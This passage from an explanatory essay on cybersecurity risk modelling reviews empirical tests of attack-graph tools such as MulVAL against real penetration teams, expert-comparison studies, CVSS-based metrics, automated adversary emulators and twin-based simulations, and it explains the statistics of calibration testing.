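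MulVAL received an accurate description of the networks and firewall rules, together with a list of each machine's vulnerabilities from a commercial scanner called Nexpose. It found 495,360 attack paths. For each machine, Sommestad and Sandström then compared whether MulVAL had found a way to gain full control with whether the attackers had gained it:

| MulVAL's classification | Taken over | Not taken over | Share taken over |
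|---|---|---|---|
| Possible (80 machines) | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible (119 machines) | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers took over machines that MulVAL had classified as "impossible" at more than three times the rate of those it had classified as "possible". With "possible" as the higher estimate, MulVAL scores 0.34 on the ranking measure described above, which is worse than guessing. A random selection of 80 machines would have included about 16 of the 40 that were taken over, whereas the 80 that MulVAL classified as "possible" included six.

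In three of the 34 missed cases, MulVAL reported that attackers could reach the machine, but none of its paths contained the vulnerability the attackers used. Counting these three as correct would change the shares to 11% and 27% without changing their order.

The test checked whether MulVAL correctly identified the machines attackers could take over. MulVAL produced only a yes-or-no result for each machine, so the test did not assess any probabilities, and the 8% and 29% observed in the exercise do not measure calibration. They are also not success rates per attempt, because the attackers chose which machines to work on and spent far longer on some than on others.

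The result still matters for calculating probabilities on such graphs, because Homer and colleagues' algorithm assigns a probability of zero to any privilege that no path reaches. On these graphs, it would have assigned zero to full control of any machine with no path to it, but attackers gained full control of many of those machines within two days. Adjusting the step probabilities could not have corrected this, because the necessary steps were missing from the graphs.

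### What went wrong

The attackers compromised all 34 missed machines through vulnerabilities that the scanner had not reported. They used only seven such vulnerabilities, and took over 24 machines with one, an old Windows flaw. The 34 errors are therefore far from independent. If the scanner had found that flaw, MulVAL would have had much better data.

Better data alone would not have been enough, though. MulVAL assumed that an attacker who exploits a flaw from another machine gains only an ordinary user's rights, and needs a further exploit to gain full control. All seven of the missed flaws can give an attacker full control directly. Sommestad and Sandström corrected the two problems in turn:

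| Correction | Machines correctly predicted, of the 40 taken over |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Add the missed vulnerabilities | 13 |
| Also let them give full control | 40 |

The article's conclusion gives the last figure as all but one, which conflicts with the 40 in its results section. The difference is small, but the correction favours MulVAL because Sommestad and Sandström added exactly the flaws that the attackers had used. An analyst making an estimate before an attack would not know which flaws those would be.

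MulVAL also predicts all 40 if one adds the missed flaws and counts any level of access as a success. But it then classifies the vast majority of the machines that survived as possible to compromise, so its results give a company almost no help in choosing what to repair.

After the missed vulnerabilities had been added, MulVAL predicted the right machine in 13 cases, but none of its predicted routes completely matched the actual attack. These routes included an extra step to gain higher privileges, or reused an administrator account from elsewhere in the network. In a probabilistic model, an unnecessary step with a probability of 0.5 would halve the estimate for that route.

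The 74 machines that MulVAL wrongly classified as possible to take over are weaker evidence against it than the 34, because another team, or the same teams with another week, might have taken over many of them. The attackers tried and failed on some of these machines, and scanned others but found nothing worth trying. They rarely used a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths.

### Objections to the test

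Sommestad and Sandström answer several objections to their own test, including that two teams of Swedish specialists do not represent attackers in general. They agree, but argue that the teams were a fair match for MulVAL because the teams and MulVAL both relied on publicly known vulnerabilities. They also expect a useful prediction to correlate somewhat with the success of other kinds of attacker.

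A related objection is that the teams chose their targets. Attacks on randomly selected machines would probably have included more with no chance of success, which MulVAL might have classified correctly. Sommestad and Sandström reply that real attackers do not choose at random either, and that people looking for exploitable flaws should have favoured the machines that MulVAL had marked as possible to compromise. This is a good answer to the claim that the selection caused the 34 misses. It is less helpful for judging how many of the other 74 machines were truly safe, because that requires knowing how hard the teams tried.

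The networks were unrealistically vulnerable, but Sommestad and Sandström think this should have made the task easier, since programs have the best information about old and well-known flaws. They also checked the attackers' logs for errors against screen recordings of half the attackers, and found only that some failed attempts were missing from the logs.

The most serious objection is that the exercise tested the scanner rather than MulVAL. Sommestad and Sandström accept part of this, but point out that MulVAL still missed 27 of the 40 machines when it was given the vulnerabilities the scanner had missed. Researchers have also promoted attack graphs as useful because a scanner can supply their data automatically. Sommestad and Sandström cite an earlier comparison, which found that scanners detect only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network and gave no reason to expect better results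 from the scanner MulVAL's developers recommend.

Finally, "possible" might mean only that an attack has some chance above zero. If so, the 74 machines that survived are not errors. But "impossible" would then have to mean no chance, and the 34 machines that were compromised would count even more heavily against MulVAL. Its rule about user rights also doesn't fit this reading, because a worst-case model would assume that an exploit gives the attacker full control.

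One test of one program with one scanner can't show that all attack graphs predict badly. Sommestad and Sandström call for further tests. As a simple fix, they suggest using CVSS impact ratings to guess which flaws give full control. This would have worked for six of the seven missed flaws, but only if someone had already found them.

### Comparing models with experts

Real attacks are expensive to stage, so some researchers ask experts whether a model's results look right. The Cyber Security Modelling Language (CySeMoL) and its successor, P²CySeMoL, are two such probabilistic models. The user describes a company's systems and how they connect, and the program supplies the relationships between attacks and defences. In *P2CySeMoL*, Holm, Shahzad and colleagues (2015) report validating the successor with literature, surveys, experts, observations, experiments and case studies.

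*Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a thesis written with the company ABB, compared P²CySeMoL with security experts using a model of a real industrial control system. Four experts and the tool each worked out how an attacker might proceed in a given scenario. The results were put into a standard form, and a fifth expert, who worked for ABB, graded how probable each attack path seemed. The thesis calls this a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's.

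The fifth expert found P²CySeMoL's paths as probable as those of the human experts. An earlier study tested CySeMoL the same way and got consistent results. This is encouraging for a program that doesn't require security expertise, but the later test used only one judge and one system, and nobody tried any of the attack paths.

Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than agreement with observed attacks because experts and models can share the same mistake. An expert who had relied on the scanner's report in the MulVAL test would also have overlooked the flaw that led to the loss of 24 machines. Shared mistakes are more likely when experts helped shape the model, as the administrator at Kansas State University did. The judge in the thesis also graded how probable each path seemed, which doesn't test calibration. If the experts and the model all gave an attack a 20% chance but attackers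 succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts, the shared estimate would be four times the observed rate.

Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues (2024) tested coreLang, a modelling language they had developed at the Swedish university KTH. In *Empirical evaluation of a threat modeling language as a cybersecurity assessment tool*, they compared its simulated attacks with expert assessments, data from penetration-testing training, and random guesses. According to KTH's *coreLang validation*, they hypothesised that the simulations would on average be at least as correct as the experts, especially for complex systems.

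Other tests would also benefit from including random guesses. Experts may do badly on an unfamiliar network, and a model that matches them could then be no better than chance. The MulVAL results show that even a model that researchers had developed and cited for years may do no better than chance.

### Severity scores and the speed of attacks

An exercise can also test the numbers that go into a model. In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) examined 18 ways to combine the CVSS scores of a machine's flaws into one measure of its security. They compared each measure with the time attackers needed in 34 successful attacks, using logs from an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants.

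They concluded that CVSS data alone do not accurately represent how long an attacker needs to compromise a system. This is another reason, besides the problems with the conversion formulas, to distrust leaf values derived only from severity scores. Measures that used more of the CVSS data correlated better with the times to compromise, and measures that considered all of a machine's flaws were more promising than those based only on the most severe one.

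That last finding adds to the doubts about Kansas State University's grouping method, which counts only the easiest flaw to exploit in each program. But the exercise compared measures for whole machines, so it doesn't show how much the other flaws in a single program matter.

With 34 attacks, the data can establish only fairly strong relationships. A correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level, and if 18 measures were all unrelated to time to compromise, about one would still pass that test by chance. The sample also includes only successful attacks. Machines that were never compromised during the exercise have no recorded time to compromise, so the sample omits the targets that a good measure should rate as most secure.

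### Four automated attackers on the same network

An automated attacker can repeat an attack many times under the same conditions, which human teams cannot do because they learn from each attempt. Holm and Helgeson (2026) used this repeatability in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* to compare four programs that choose and carry out attack steps without an operator. They left out tools based on large language models, which they said still needed human guidance.

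In November and December 2024, Holm and Helgeson completed 283 test attacks on a network of 56 machines in eight segments. The network ran on a cyber range, an isolated environment built for such tests. An attack could reach two of the segments only by passing through other machines. Each attack started with access to one workstation, through either an ordinary user account or an administrator account, on either Windows or Linux. It lasted six hours, after which the researchers restored every machine to its original state.

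| Program | Machines found, of 56 | Machines taken over, of the other 55 | ATT&CK techniques supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | 56 | 53 | 49% |
| Caldera | 15 | 4 | 54% |
| Infection Monkey | 13 | 0 | 10% |
| Deep Exploit | 0 | 0 | 6% |

The first two columns of figures are averages over all tests. Lore compromised 97% of the machines, Caldera 7%, and the other two none, even though the target, time limit and starting positions were the same. An estimate for "an automated attacker" on this network would therefore be almost meaningless without the name of the program.

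The number of ATT&CK techniques each program supported would have been a poor predictor of the results. Caldera supported slightly more than Lore but couldn't combine them as well. Getting further in an attack required long sequences in which one step supplied what the next one needed, such as passwords from one machine that gave access to another. A model that scored each technique separately would miss this difference.

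Caldera took over other machines only when it started with an account that had administrator rights on all the Windows workstations. If Holm and Helgeson divided the tests evenly among the four starting accounts, its average of four machines means about 16 from that account and none from the others. The 7% is therefore too low for an intruder who starts with that account and too high for one who starts with any of the other three.

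More time would probably not have changed the order. Lore had taken over nearly all the machines after about three hours, and the other programs reached their limits quickly. Timed trees in which every step eventually succeeds cannot represent such limits.

These tests had no active defence. The machines had no antivirus software, and the monitoring system only recorded alerts. Lore set off an average of 9,983 high-priority alerts per test, so a monitoring team that responded to them might well have stopped it. Deep Exploit set off 9,718 without taking over any machines, which shows that the number of alerts is a poor measure of an attacker's progress.

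Lore is also Holm and Helgeson's own program. They acknowledge that the comparison was biased in Lore's favour because the network resembled those it had encountered before. They had not trained Lore on this network, and they published their data, but it may score well below 97% on an unfamiliar network. They plan further tests on public hacking challenges that they did not design.

### Checking simulated intrusions

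Simulations can produce thousands of attack attempts without real attackers. Baiardi and Sammartino (2025) simulate intrusions using a "security twin", which is a detailed model of a company's network, and a second model that represents the attacker. *A Quantitative Framework for the Validation of Twin-Based Cyber Defense* proposes checking both the twin and the simulated intrusions.

They check the twin against the live network. If one machine sends a message to another, for example, the twin should contain that connection. They also scan real machines to see whether the twin lists the same vulnerabilities. For each step of a simulated intrusion, they check that the attacker has the necessary privileges and information, that a path to the target exists, and that the time taken agrees with the twin. Combining the simulations gives a graph of possible intrusions that shows how often each step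 succeeded or failed.

These checks can find errors, such as a predicted attack through a connection that a firewall blocks. Baiardi and Sammartino claim that validation eliminates false positives, meaning routes that would not work in the real system, and that enough simulations can reduce the chance of missing a valid route below any chosen level. Both claims hold only if the twin is accurate. If a scan misses a vulnerability, it will be missing from both the twin and the check on the twin, as would have happened if Nexpose had been used to scan for the flaws in the MulVAL test.

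The simulated success rates follow from the probabilities the analyst enters, so they are not independent evidence either. If an analyst gives a step a probability of 0.5, about 5,000 of 10,000 simulated attempts at it will succeed, even if real attackers succeed only 20% of the time. Running more simulations reduces the random error in the result but does not correct the analyst's estimate. Baiardi and Sammartino acknowledge that a twin can miss unauthorized equipment and unknown vulnerabilities, and that using a single value for each success probability is a simplification. They do not compare the simulated intrusions with recorded attacks.

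### Testing the probability of a whole attack

A calibration test checks whether attacks given a 10% chance succeed 10% of the time. It needs probabilities that the analyst wrote down in advance and real attempts to compare them with, and none of the following studies had both. Sommestad and Sandström used real attacks but had no probabilities, Holm and Helgeson measured success rates without predicting them, and Baiardi and Sammartino had probabilities but did not compare them with real attacks.

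Such a test also needs many different networks. Attempts on the same network tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of attempts on separate ones. If each network receives m attempts and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then n attempts are worth only:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If outcomes on the same network have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, 30 attempts on each of ten networks provide about as much information as 44 independent attempts, which is too little to support a claim of 1%. Holm and Helgeson's 283 tests all used one network, so they measured the four programs' performance there precisely but provide little evidence about other networks.

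Recording how far each attempt gets makes a small test more informative. Suppose independent attackers make 100 attempts against companies like the one in the running example:

| Step | Expected to complete it | Observed | Estimated conditional probability | Observed conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the network | 44 | 40 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gain higher privileges | 22 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
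| Reach the server | 13.2 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Remove the data unstopped | 6.6 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The nine thefts give no good reason to doubt the total of 0.066, because nine or more would occur about one time in five if it were correct. But 30 of the 40 attackers who got in also gained higher privileges. If the estimate of 0.5 for that step were correct, 30 or more would do so only about one time in 1,000. Raising that estimate to 0.75 and leaving the others unchanged increases the total from 0.066 to 0.099.
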